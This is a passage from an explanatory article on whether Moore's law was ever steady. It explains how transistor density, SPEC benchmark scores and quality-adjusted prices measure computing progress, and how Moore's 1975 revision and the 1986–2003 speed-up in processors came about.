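# Was Moore's law ever steady? Changes in the measured pace of computing improvement

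## How the pace of computing is measured, and what an acceleration would look like

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. In 1965, Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, put that interval at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. Popular accounts usually treat the law as one unbroken trend. In *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), Our World in Data plotted transistor counts from 1970 onwards and concluded that they had doubled about every two years for more than half a century.

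Counting transistors is only one way to measure computing. By other measures, the pace has changed several times over those decades, sometimes speeding up and sometimes slowing down. Some people attribute the faster periods to engineers using computers to design the next ones. The rival explanations are physics, chip architecture, the organisation of the industry and its markets. Choosing between these explanations first requires knowing what was growing and how fast.

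### Chips, processors, memory and nodes

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wires between them. According to lithography specialist Chris Mack's 2015 IEEE Spectrum article *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the American company Fairchild Semiconductor announced the first silicon integrated circuit in 1961, and it had four transistors. By 2020 the processor in an expensive phone had about 100 million transistors per square millimetre. Manufacturers print the circuit patterns with light onto a round silicon wafer, then cut the wafer into chips.

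A microprocessor is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. Its microarchitecture is its internal organisation, as distinct from how its transistors are made. A DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chip holds the data the processor is working on. Each cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a single bit as electric charge.

DRAM repeats one small cell, so it is easy to design, and its makers could push their most advanced production methods to the limit. Mollick (2006) pointed out in *Establishing Moore's Law* that microprocessors tended to be harder to design than to produce. If better design software sped up progress, the effect would therefore more likely show up in microprocessors than in DRAM.

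A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, and the technology cycle is the time from one node to the next. Traditionally, each node cut the size of the smallest feature on the chip by 30 percent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, a circuit element took up about half the area, and about twice as many fitted in the same space.

Counting nodes is a poor way to measure the pace. Nodes are named after a length in nanometres, which stopped matching a real dimension of the transistor in the mid-1990s. The journalist Samuel K. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, gave the example of the 130-nanometre node, whose transistors had gates 70 nanometres long. A new node also no longer guarantees a doubling of density. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production at its 2-nanometre node in the last quarter of 2025, and its engineers Yeap and Lin put the chip density at a little more than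 1.15 times that of the 3-nanometre node.

### Four measures

**Components per chip** is the quantity in Moore's law. Moore's original version was narrower than the one people usually quote, because it concerned the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon among them, but beyond some point defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises.

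**Transistor density** is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. The number per chip can grow faster than density because manufacturers can also make chips bigger. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, separated the two measures using the densest Fairchild or Intel product of each year from 1959 to 2013. Transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months later, while density doubled every 17 months and then every 33. Growth in chip area, which doubled every 8.3 years, made up the difference. Doubling rates add, so one doubling every 33 months from density and one every 8.3 years from area give one doubling of transistors per chip about every 25 months. In the later period, the doubling time is therefore about a third longer when measured by density than when measured by transistors per chip.

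Transistor density also depends on which part of a chip is measured, because a processor's memory arrays have a regular layout that packs transistors more tightly than its logic circuits do. A company that quotes the density of a memory array will report a higher number than one that averages over a whole processor.

**Benchmark speed** is the time a machine takes to run a fixed set of programs. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, has published the standard set for processors since 1989. For each program, SPEC divides the time on an agreed reference machine by the time on the machine under test. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run one program in the current version, which plays the board game Othello, so a machine that takes 2,956 seconds scores 12.7. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. In a throughput version, the tester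 runs several copies at once and counts the work done per unit of time.

Long-run charts of SPEC scores are less reliable than they look. SPEC replaces the test programs every few years and offers no formula for converting scores between its 2017 and 2026 versions. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2012) links the older versions using estimated scaling factors. The scores also depend on memory and on the compiler, the software that translates a program into the processor's instructions. The speed score no longer isolates a single processor core, because SPEC (2026) built more parallel work into its integer speed tests to use chips with many cores.

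**Quality-adjusted price** is the price of a chip after allowing for its improved capability. If this year's chip costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, the quality-adjusted price has halved. Adjusting for capability is difficult, and indexes do it differently. The official American index tracks the price of each individual model from period to period. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate what buyers pay for characteristics such as speed.

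The choice of method can affect the measured pace more than anything else. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) found that its preferred hedonic index of microprocessor prices fell by 43 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, halving every fifteen months, while the official index fell by 8 percent a year, halving every eight years. A later version of the paper (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argued that the official index was probably inaccurate because Intel's posted prices had come to change much less over each chip's life. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) instead found a marked slowdown, using another hedonic index for Intel desktop processors. Prices also depend on the markup, the ratio of a chip's price to its average cost. When competition reduces the markup, prices fall faster than costs, even without any technical improvement.

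These measures can change at different rates for years at a time. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions a second when it came out in 1989. By 1991 Intel was selling a version that ran 41 million, and Mollick noted that it had the same number of transistors.

The pace also differs by type of chip. According to IEEE Spectrum, logic chips such as microprocessors have doubled their component counts about every two years since the early 1970s, while memory chips doubled theirs about every 18 months. The memory-chip rate is one origin of the popular 18-month version of Moore's law. In an interview reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore denied ever having said 18 months and traced the figure to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was talking about computer performance.

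### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity that grows by a fixed proportion g every year doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

At 41 percent a year, for instance, g is 0.41 and T is 0.693 / 0.344, or about 2.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| 59% | 1.5 years | about 100-fold |
| 52% | 1.7 years | 66-fold |
| 41% | 2 years | 31-fold |
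| 25% | 3.1 years | 9-fold |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4-fold |

Small differences in annual growth become large over time. After a decade, growth of 52 percent a year produces more than twice as much improvement as growth of 41 percent.

Charts of computing progress nearly always use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. If a quantity starts at y₀ and grows at a constant annual rate g, its value after t years is y₀(1 + g)^t. The logarithm of that value is log y₀ + t × log(1 + g), which plots as a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate. If growth accelerates, the line gets steeper. Ever-larger absolute gains are not evidence of acceleration, because growth at a constant rate also produces them.

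Changes in pace are hard to see over long periods. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) summarizes more than forty years of microprocessor design as a 1.4-fold improvement each year. The 2012 textbook chapter divides much of the same history into three periods: about 25 percent a year until 1986, 52 percent until 2003, and at most 22 percent after that. Compounded from 1978 to 2010, those rates give a gain of about 30,000-fold, or an average of 38 percent a year. That average is close to Hennessy's figure, but it doesn't match the rate in any of the three periods.

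A straight line at 38 percent a year would still look like a good fit. It stays within a factor of 2.4 of the three-period path, a gap of less than one centimetre on a logarithmic chart ten centimetres high. The growth rate can double, then fall by more than half, and the plotted path will wobble only slightly. Flamm similarly complained that the logarithmic scale on a chart of Intel processor scores obscured a steep slowdown after 2000.

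### The feedback argument and how to test it

According to the feedback argument, better chips make better computers, which engineers use to design the next chips faster or more cheaply. If the effect is strong enough, progress should keep speeding up.

The loop certainly exists. Flamm called chip manufacturing a self-reinforcing process, because cheaper hardware lowered the cost of the modelling and engineering behind later chips. SPEC's 2026 programs include some that synthesise logic circuits, place and route them, and simulate new computer designs, so a processor's score now partly reflects how well it runs chip designers' software. But the loop could be weak, or could only offset the growing difficulty of the work. In Flamm's account, it operated during decades when new nodes arrived at regular intervals of two or three years.

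Each speed-up or slowdown in the record therefore raises three questions:

1. Is the change real in the data?
2. Did it come from manufacturing, from architecture, or from markets and organisation?
3. Did a new design tool come first, and would the gain have failed without it?

A real change is a structural break, a date at which the average growth rate shifts by more than chance would explain. A change of benchmark can also make the growth rate appear to shift. In Flamm's estimates for Intel desktop processors, the growth rate of integer performance falls by almost half twice between 1995 and 2016. Both drops coincide with a switch from one SPEC benchmark suite to the next, and growth hardly changes within each suite. On this evidence alone, part of the slowdown might come from the change of benchmark. Clock rates, the number of ticks per second that pace a processor's work, don't depend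 on SPEC and make the case for a real slowdown much stronger. Hennessy and Patterson found that they grew by almost 40 percent a year from 1986 to 2003 and by less than 1 percent a year afterwards.

Comparing measures also helps to identify the cause of a change. When density and speed rise together, the likely cause is manufacturing. When speed rises on an unchanged transistor count, as it did with the 486, the cause is design. Prices that fall faster than the cost of making a transistor suggest stiffer competition, or better designs that the cost figure leaves out. These causes overlap. Flamm attributed the faster arrival of nodes in the 1990s to a road map that coordinated chip makers and their suppliers, a change in organisation that sped up advances in manufacturing.

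The effect of design tools is the hardest to judge. In one sense every modern chip depends on software, because nobody could lay out a billion transistors by hand. But the feedback argument concerns whether a particular speed-up depended on a particular tool, and the answer depends on what was holding progress back. According to Mollick, production methods in the late 1960s were advancing faster than designers could use them. Mack saw a similar gap in 2015. Manufacturers could economically place more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, but few chips came close, largely because designs had not kept up. A better design tool can raise the pace in such conditions, but it can do much less when the obstacle is heat or the difficulty of printing finer features.

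A tool could raise the pace without supporting the feedback argument. Suppose a quantity doubles every 24 months, and a new tool arrives after the second doubling. The invented figures below show three things that might happen next.

| Effect of the tool | Length of six successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| Temporary boost | 24, 24, 18, 18, 24, 24 |
| Higher steady rate | 24, 24, 18, 18, 18, 18 |
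| Rising rate | 24, 24, 21, 18, 15, 12 |

With a temporary boost, designers make the improvements that the tool allows and then return to the old pace. On a logarithmic chart, the line rises to a higher level and then continues parallel to its old path. A higher steady rate makes the line steeper, but it stays straight after the change. Only a rising rate makes the line curve upwards for as long as the effect lasts, and this is the pattern to expect if the feedback argument is right.

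The temporary boost and the higher steady rate produce exactly the same data for the first three years after the tool arrives, so it takes a long record to tell them apart. But SPEC replaced its 1995 and 2000 benchmark suites after only five or six years each.

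## 1965 to 1975: a doubling every year, then every two years

In 1965 the trade magazine Electronics asked Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the semiconductor industry. His reply, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. This was the first change of pace in Moore's law, and Moore published his reasons for it, including the numbers behind them.

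### Five points and a cost curve

Integrated circuits were still hard to sell in 1965. Moore recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that many customers wanted to buy single transistors and design their own circuits, so he based his case for integrated circuits on cost. He estimated that the cost per component was lowest with about 10 components on a chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected that number to reach 1,000 in 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975.

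The figure of 65,000 came from a second graph, of actual chips, which had only five points. The first was Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, counted as one component, and the last was a chip of about 60 components that, according to IEEE Spectrum, Fairchild was still preparing to release. The points lay close to a line representing a doubling every year. At that rate, one component in 1959 becomes 64 (2⁶) in 1965 and 65,536 (2¹⁶) in 1975.

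The cost figures alone would have produced a lower forecast. A rise from 10 components to 50 in three years is a doubling about every 15 months, and ten more years at that rate would give about 11,000. Moore linked the two graphs by assuming that the most complex chip on sale would never be far above the cheapest point, because costs climbed so steeply beyond it.

Flamm pointed out that Moore also reached his figure of 65,000 components without counting on finer lines. Manufacturers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch. At that density, 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Moore expected manufacturers to stack the wiring in layers above the components, so that it took up no silicon, and to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. His total was nearly right, but he was wrong about part of how the industry would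 reach it. By 1975 lines were much finer, and Moore was projecting a chip of only 0.09 square inches for 1980.

### Sixteen doublings and their sources

Moore reviewed the forecast in a 1975 conference paper, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. His latest data point was a new Intel memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. The chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which holds data as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000 times, and Moore split that rise into three factors.

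**Larger chips** accounted for about a 20-fold increase. Chips could grow only as manufacturers reduced the number of defects in a given area. Moore later said that one change that helped was projecting the circuit pattern onto the wafer instead of pressing the mask (the stencil that carries the pattern) against it.

**Finer lines** accounted for about a 32-fold increase in components per chip. The first integrated circuits of 1961 had lines about 25 micrometres wide, and the 1975 chip had lines of 5 micrometres. Moore averaged the widths of the lines and the gaps between them, because both take up room. Cutting that average to a fifth fits 25 times as many components into the same space. Moore's figure of 32 comes from a trend line he fitted to the data, measured over the full period from 1959 to 1975.

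Together these two factors give a 640-fold increase (20 × 32). Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness".

| Source of growth | Gain, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 3.2 years |
| Cleverness | 100-fold | 6.6 | 2.4 years |
| All three | about 65,000-fold | 16 | 1 year |
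| Larger chips and finer lines only | 640-fold | 9.3 | 1.7 years |

Cleverness meant wasting less silicon. Much of an early chip's surface held no components, because it was used to isolate neighbouring components electrically or to carry wiring. Engineers found ways to isolate components in less space. They then adopted MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistors, which pack more tightly than the earlier kind, and shrank each component towards the smallest size the printing process allowed.

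The CCD left little room for packing components more tightly. The components inside its memory array need no contacts, and the electrodes sit as close together as the printing process permits. Moore doubted that better packing alone could add even another factor of four, and he expected any such gain only in chips that read their data out in sequence. He allowed a factor of four as the upper limit for all future cleverness. At the old rate of one doubling every 2.4 years, a fourfold gain would be used up in about five years.

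Moore saw no such limit for the other two factors, chip area and line width. Chips could keep growing because defects could be reduced for as long as it was profitable, and wafers were growing about as fast as chips. Individual transistors with features smaller than a micrometre already worked, so lines could again shrink to a fifth of their width before any basic problem appeared. Moore estimated that these two factors had supplied about half of the progress so far, so on their own they would give half a doubling a year, or one doubling every two years.

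Their share is higher in the table, at 9.3 of 16 doublings, or 58 percent. In 1995 Moore agreed that it was "more like 60 percent" and explained that he had settled for half because the data were rough. Doubling every 1.7 years instead of every two gives nearly twice as many components after a decade.

Cleverness is whatever growth the other two factors leave unexplained, so any error in the total changes its share. Ilkka Tuomi found one in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). Moore plotted the CCD at about 32,000 components, or two for each bit, but calculated as if it had about twice as many. With 32,000 components, the contribution from cleverness falls to about 50-fold, which is still the largest of the three. If each bit counts as one component, it falls to 26-fold, less than the contribution from finer lines. This objection does not undermine the forecast, because the growth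 in chip area and the shrinking of lines do not depend on how anyone counts the CCD's components.

### Was the cleverness software?

Evidence of how people drew chips at the time suggests that design tools did not produce the cleverness, which was the largest factor in the industry's fastest decade and a half.

Making a mask was manual work. The Computer History Museum's *Mask Making facility at GM-e (1964)* (2017) describes how staff at one company drew the circuit at 500 times its final size on gridded plastic film. They laid Rubylith, a clear film with a red coating, over the drawing and cut along the lines with a knife that ran on rails. *Rubylith operators*, a photograph from about 1970 in the museum's collection, shows Intel staff still cutting designs by hand, which a camera would then reduce to mask size.

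Engineers also did layout, the step of deciding where each component goes, on paper. Graham Etchells, who later worked for the design-software company Synopsys, wrote in *Custom Layout Insights* (2016) that layout engineers drew on large sheets of grid paper, with a different colour for each layer of the chip. When he used early computer drafting systems from the company Calma in the late 1970s, people still considered them revolutionary.

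By the mid-1970s computers had begun to help with chip layout, but only after people had decided where everything went. In *Development of the MOS Technology 6502*, an online discussion of an early microprocessor, Harry Bawcom recalls seeing the process at Motorola. An operator at a Calma machine converted a finished drawing into coordinates, and the coordinate file drove the Rubylith cutter, so people no longer had to cut the Rubylith by hand.

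Mollick took a different view in his 2006 history of the law. He wrote that designers learned to use more of the silicon in these years partly because of computer-aided design, though he named no particular tool or chip that depended on it. His other explanation, the arrival of memory chips, fits the evidence better. A memory chip repeats the same cell thousands of times, so any space an engineer saves in that cell is multiplied across the array. The last chip on Moore's graph, a CCD, was a memory chip.

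The improvements Moore listed were also changes to the devices themselves: better isolation, MOS transistors and an array without contacts. Engineers could use drafting software to record such ideas, but it did not generate them. In 1965 Moore had mentioned "design automation procedures" only as something engineers might devise to save engineering costs on chips made in small numbers.

The surviving recollections cover only a few companies, and some engineers may have used computers to simulate circuits before drawing them. Even so, the timing fits the feedback argument poorly, because computer drafting was still a novelty in the late 1970s, when the gains from cleverness had already largely run out and the pace had fallen.

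### The slope changed at once

Moore expected the slowdown to begin around the end of the decade, because he knew about products that Intel had not yet announced. A 64-kilobit CCD memory was nearly ready and a 256-kilobit version was in development, and he thought they would keep the industry at the old rate for a few more years.

Neither reached the market. Engineers discovered that memory chips occasionally lost bits at random and traced the fault to alpha particles from the packaging material. A particle passing through the silicon released enough charge to destroy a stored bit, and CCDs were especially sensitive to these particles. Intel instead used its CCDs to study the same fault in DRAM. According to Tuomi, even the 16-kilobit CCD was on sale for only a few months.

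The pace therefore slowed in about 1975, as Moore's own calculation had implied, and not in 1980. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) reports that a 64-kilobit DRAM was due in 1976 on the old trend, but none was commercially available until 1979. Chips had reached 16 kilobits in 1975, so capacity quadrupled in four years, doubling every two years.

Moore's 1995 paper tracked the two remaining sources of growth, chip area and finer lines, for another twenty years. Chip area had grown slightly more slowly than before, though the difference was within the error of the data. The density gained from finer lines had grown at almost exactly the same exponential rate for 35 years. The total component count had slowed because the third source of growth had run out, while printing technology improved at much the same rate as before. Burg and Ausubel's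 fit to Intel chips, which leaves out chip area, also has a later period of slower growth.

Progress before 1975 was less regular than a straight line suggests. Moore's graph has a gap between 1965 and 1968, when, according to Mollick, designs lagged behind production methods. Moore wrote in a 1979 article, quoted by Tuomi, that designs lagged because packages had too few connections to link complex chips together and companies struggled to define complex products that would sell in volume. As chips became more specialised, the number of designs grew rapidly. Moore remembered discussing how to design and make several hundred new types a week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100.

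Two new products, the pocket calculator and the memory chip, ended the stall in the late 1960s. A calculator needed only four chips with about 40 pins each, and it sold in large enough numbers to pay for the design work. Memory chips were easy to design, and every computer maker could use them. Design was a real obstacle at the time, and a better tool might have helped, but the industry recovered because of these new markets. Moore wrote that it had "simply circumvented" its earlier problems, and by 1979 he was worried about the growing effort of designing chips.

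### Where "18 months" came from

The popular 18-month version of the law matches neither of Moore's forecasts. Moore credited it to Dave House, an Intel colleague. In Moore's account, quoted in The Chip Letter, House reasoned that computer performance would double every 18 months because the number of transistors doubled every two years and the transistors were also getting faster. The calculation works if transistor speed doubles every six years, or rises by about 12 percent a year.

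Flamm traced the 18-month figure to memory chips. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, a new process node arrived about every three years, along with a DRAM chip that stored four times as many bits as the last. Quadrupling every three years is the same as doubling every 18 months, and the industry adopted this rate as its working version of Moore's law.

Moore's two size factors nearly account for that rate. At the rates in the table, larger chips and finer lines together give 3.4-fold growth in three years, so a quadrupling needs only another 1.2-fold from other sources. Flamm described several possible ones, including smaller memory cells and extra layers of wiring, so cleverness still contributed after 1975, though less than before.

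The two explanations are compatible, since House's concerns performance and Flamm's concerns the number of bits, but people later mixed them up. Tuomi found a caption in the magazine Physics Today that defined Moore's law as a fourfold increase in transistors every three years, printed under a graph in which they doubled about every 26 months. In April 2002 Intel stated on its website that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling every 18 months.

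Another derivation of the 18-month figure appears to rest on a misreading. A 2003 article in Semiconductor Digest cites Moore for the claim that larger chips and finer lines raised the component count by nearly 60 percent a year, which would double it in about 18 months. But Moore's 60 percent was the share of past progress that came from those two factors. On a logarithmic scale, 60 percent of a yearly doubling is 52 percent growth a year, which doubles the count in 20 months.

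Moore denied only that he had predicted a doubling every 18 months. In an interview in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, he said that the industry had doubled at that rate "for a while", because the slowdown had been milder than he expected.

### One law or several?

Tuomi argues more broadly that these changes make Moore's law impossible to test. In 1965 Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips on the market. In 1979 he called the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he showed from 1977 and 1978 fell below it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Others then applied the law to processing power and the price of computing.

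The date assigned to a chip also depends on the criterion used. Tuomi noted that the 16-kilobit DRAM belongs in 1976 if dated by its introduction, but in about 1983 if dated by the volume shipped, which is probably a better guide to when it was cheapest to make. The 1965 forecast failed if taken literally, because no chip with 65,000 components existed in 1975, and the CCD used in place of one was probably not the cheapest way to buy a component. Tuomi concluded that the law had never been valid.

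In Tuomi's figures for Intel microprocessors, the number of transistors rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, an average doubling time of about 24 months. The pace varied within that period. His fitted trends give a doubling time of 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the introduction of the 386 processor, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Growth later sped up again, partly because Intel put memory on the same chip as the processor. One Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later, with added memory, had 19 million.

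Mollick also argued that Moore's law was a series of different laws, each suited to the industry of its day, which people later remembered as a single accurate one. He attributed this memory partly to two popular 1977 articles by Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph without stating in the label that it showed only "complex" circuits, so readers could not tell that Moore had left out the simpler chips of the late 1960s.

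The historian Christophe Lécuyer went further in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), arguing that Moore designed the law as a tool to push innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. On that view, the law was partly a target, and companies that worked to meet it helped make the trend look regular.

Moore's defenders have a good reply to the charge that he adjusted the law to fit known results, at least for the 1975 change. His switch from the cheapest chip to the most complex one followed from his original assumption that the two would be close together. He announced the new rate in advance and gave reasons that others could check, so his error about the timing was easy to see. He also predicted five more years of annual doubling, which someone fitting the law to known results would have had no reason to do.

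The criticism is stronger against the idea that one steady law lasted sixty years. IEEE Spectrum's Chris Mack, who is sympathetic to Moore, accepts that the law's meaning changed repeatedly. In his account, it first meant putting more components on each chip, and in later decades it meant making each transistor smaller and cheaper, even on chips whose transistor count did not rise. Transistors shrank in both periods. Moore measured that shrinkage the same way in 1975 and 1995, and its rate hardly changed, even as the doubling time for components per chip went from one year to nearly two.

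## 1986 to 2003: processor speed grows by half every year

After 1975 the number of components on a chip grew more slowly. About a decade later, the speed at which the best processors ran programs began to grow much faster. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that this speed grew by about 25 percent a year before the mid-1980s and by about 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003.

Transistor counts don't show this speed-up. In Tuomi's figures for Intel, they grew more slowly after the 386 processor of 1985 than before it.

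Hennessy and Patterson's chart starts in 1978 with the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer made by Digital Equipment Corporation, and gives the speed of each later machine as a multiple of the VAX's speed. A 1996 workstation with a 500-megahertz Digital Alpha chip scores 481, and a 2003 machine with a 3.2-gigahertz Intel Xeon scores 6,043. The chart follows the fastest machines of each year, which are all VAX minicomputers at first and microprocessor-based machines later.

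This change of machine makes the break in the mid-1980s look larger than it was. Hennessy and Patterson estimated that microprocessor performance grew roughly 35 percent a year from the late 1970s. Linley Gwennap's 1995 survey *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily* reported faster growth for Intel's x86 family, the processors used in most personal computers, at about 40 percent a year from 1979 until the 486 of 1989 and 50 percent after that. Part of the jump from 25 to 52 percent therefore came from microprocessors overtaking a type of machine that had been improving more slowly.

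### Joining one SPEC version to the next

Hennessy and Patterson's series spans several versions of the SPEC tests, which SPEC replaced in 1992, 1995, 2000 and 2006. Researchers link two versions by working out a conversion from machines with scores on both.

*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012), a Stanford database of 790 processors, uses the simplest method of converting scores from an old version of a benchmark to a new one. It multiplies each old score by the geometric mean of the new-to-old score ratios for machines tested on both versions. Suppose three machines score 10, 20 and 40 on the old version and 500, 900 and 2,200 on the new one. The ratios are 50, 45 and 55, and their geometric mean is 49.8. An older machine that scored 5 on the old version then gets an estimated score of 249 on the new one, although nobody ran the new programs on it.

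Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, checked how well such conversions predict real scores. A single factor for converting scores from the 1995 version to the 2000 version explained 78 percent of the variation in the new scores. A regression that also used each machine's old score and details such as clock rate explained 89 percent. The right ratio seems to differ between slow and fast machines, and a single factor will misestimate some of their scores.

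Errors in joining the test results have only a small effect on the long-run growth rate, however. A series from 1986 to 2003 needs about four joins, one to the tests used before SPEC and one for each new version in 1992, 1995 and 2000. If every join were 10 percent too high, the final figure would be 46 percent too high, and the true growth rate would be 49 percent a year instead of 52. To make 25 percent growth look like 52 percent, the joins would together have to inflate the final figure 28-fold.

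Two other problems are harder to quantify. First, the test programs change. Wang and colleagues found that only two, a compiler and a Perl interpreter, appear in every version from 1995 to 2017. Second, SPEC scores rise when compilers improve. Gwennap reported that Intel raised its ratings by about 12 percent by taking advantage of a change in SPEC's rules, and that better compilers were adding another 5 to 10 percent a year to x86 speed on top of the 50 percent. The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) also found growth of more than 50 percent a year until about 2004, but treated the absolute numbers as rough approximations.

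### When was growth fastest?

Other researchers date the fast period differently. In *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (2004), Ekman, Warg and Nilsson used SPEC's integer tests and found that performance grew by over 50 percent a year only from 1985 to 1996. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (2013), the economist Unni Pillai looked at Intel's desktop and laptop processors and dated the speed-up to 1990.

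| Source | Machines | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hennessy and Patterson | Fastest of each year | 25% before 1986, 52% to 2003, at most 22% afterwards |
| Ekman and colleagues | SPEC integer results | Over 50% in 1985–96, 41% in 1996–2004 |
| Gwennap | Fastest RISC processors | 55% in 1986–95 |
| Gwennap | Intel x86 | 40% in 1979–89, 50% in 1989–95 |
| Pillai | Intel | 28% in 1971–89, 50% in 1990–2000, 23% in 2001–08 |

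The first two rows are compatible. Hennessy and Patterson's chart rises from 481 in 1996 to 6,043 in 2003, a 12.6-fold increase, or 44 percent a year. This is close to the 41 percent that Ekman and colleagues found. Growth before 1996 must have been about 58 percent a year for the whole period to average 52 percent, so the slowdown began well before 2003, which the single line at 52 percent doesn't show.

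Pillai's starting date is later because data from Intel alone leave out the first years of the speed-up. The leading machines of the late 1980s used RISC processors, a new design described below, from companies such as MIPS, Hewlett-Packard and Sun. According to Gwennap, Hewlett-Packard's fastest RISC processor in 1989 was about 2.2 times as fast as Intel's first 486.

The 52 percent figure describes the fastest computer available, and the average computer improved much more slowly. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fitted trends to all the available SPEC integer results and found growth of only about 26 percent a year on both the 1992 and 1995 versions of the benchmark. Cheap personal computers were replacing other machines at the time, and a growing share of them in the results could have held the average down.

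### How processors got faster

A program's running time is the number of instructions the processor executes, multiplied by the number of clock ticks per instruction and the length of each tick. Designers worked to reduce the last two, and at first they accepted an increase in the number of instructions.

**Simpler instructions.** A VAX had many elaborate instructions and carried out each one as a series of smaller internal steps. *RISC I* (Patterson and Sequin, 1981) described a processor built around simple instructions instead, called a reduced instruction set computer (RISC). Every instruction had the same length, and nearly all took one tick. Only load and store instructions could access main memory. All the others worked on registers, which are small, fast storage locations inside the processor.

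The figures for a sorting program show the trade-off between executing fewer instructions and executing each one faster. The VAX executed 1.0 million instructions at about 9 clock ticks each, with a tick of 200 nanoseconds, and took 1.8 seconds. In simulation, RISC I needed 1.6 million instructions and had a longer tick of 400 nanoseconds, but it used only about 1.25 ticks per instruction and finished in 0.8 seconds.

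Pipelining overlaps the execution of instructions, which is easy when they have equal length and similar duration. Suppose an instruction passes through five steps of 10 nanoseconds each. A processor that finishes one instruction before starting the next completes one every 50 nanoseconds. A pipelined processor starts the next instruction as soon as the previous one leaves the first step, so it completes one every 10 nanoseconds, although each instruction still takes 50.

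Designers can divide the work into more, shorter steps. Ten steps of 5 nanoseconds allow a clock twice as fast as five steps of 10 nanoseconds, with the same transistors. Intel's 386 had a two-stage pipeline, and by 2004 a version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages. Longer pipelines lose more time when an instruction needs a result that is still in the pipeline, or when the program branches and the processor has started on the wrong instructions.

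A processor with duplicate circuits can start two or more instructions on the same clock tick if none depends on another. Intel's Pentium of 1993 could start two. Its successor, the Pentium Pro, could start three and run them out of order, so a delayed instruction did not hold up those behind it. Hennessy estimated that processors once took 4 to 10 ticks per instruction and, about forty years later, executed more than four instructions per tick.

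**Caches.** Main memory sped up much more slowly than processors did. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data and instructions close to the processor. By the late 1980s, designers had enough transistors to put the first level of cache on the processor chip, which avoided slow trips between chips.

According to Hennessy and Patterson, clock rates grew by less than 15 percent a year before 1986 and by almost 40 percent a year from then until 2003. Dividing growth in speed by growth in clock rate shows that the work done per clock tick grew by about 9 percent a year in both periods (1.25/1.15 and 1.52/1.40). On these rounded figures, the faster growth in clock rates accounts for the whole acceleration.

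Faster transistors account for only part of the rise in clock speed. From the 386 to the Pentium 4, the clock rate rose about 200-fold while the smallest features on the chip shrank 16-fold. Transistor speed improves roughly in line with feature size, so the other 12-fold or so came mainly from longer pipelines and faster circuit designs. Danowitz and colleagues calculated that processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz if clock rates had risen only as fast as transistor speed. For the years after 1996, Ekman and colleagues put growth in clock rates at 29 percent a year and growth in transistor speed at 20 percent.

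Maintaining the amount of work done per tick was also an achievement. With a faster clock, each wait for main memory wastes more ticks, and a longer pipeline loses more work each time the processor mispredicts a branch. Processors made up for those losses by using caches and executing multiple instructions per tick.

These designs depended on changes in both chips and the market. Hennessy and Patterson noted that a 32-bit processor could not fit on one chip until the early 1980s, when a chip could hold between 25,000 and 50,000 transistors. Few programmers still wrote in assembly language, the symbolic form of a processor's own instructions, and the Unix operating system ran on machines from different manufacturers. A company could therefore sell a processor with new instructions, and its customers would still have software to run.

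Intel kept its old x86 instruction set but adopted the new methods inside its later processors, which translated each x86 instruction into simpler, RISC-like ones. By the late 1990s, chips had so many transistors that the translation circuits used a negligible share of them.

### How much did architecture add?

Hennessy and Patterson made two estimates of what the new architectures were worth by 2003, and they differ by a factor of more than three. Both compare actual growth of 52 percent a year with a slower rate that they took as the alternative. Over n years, the gap is

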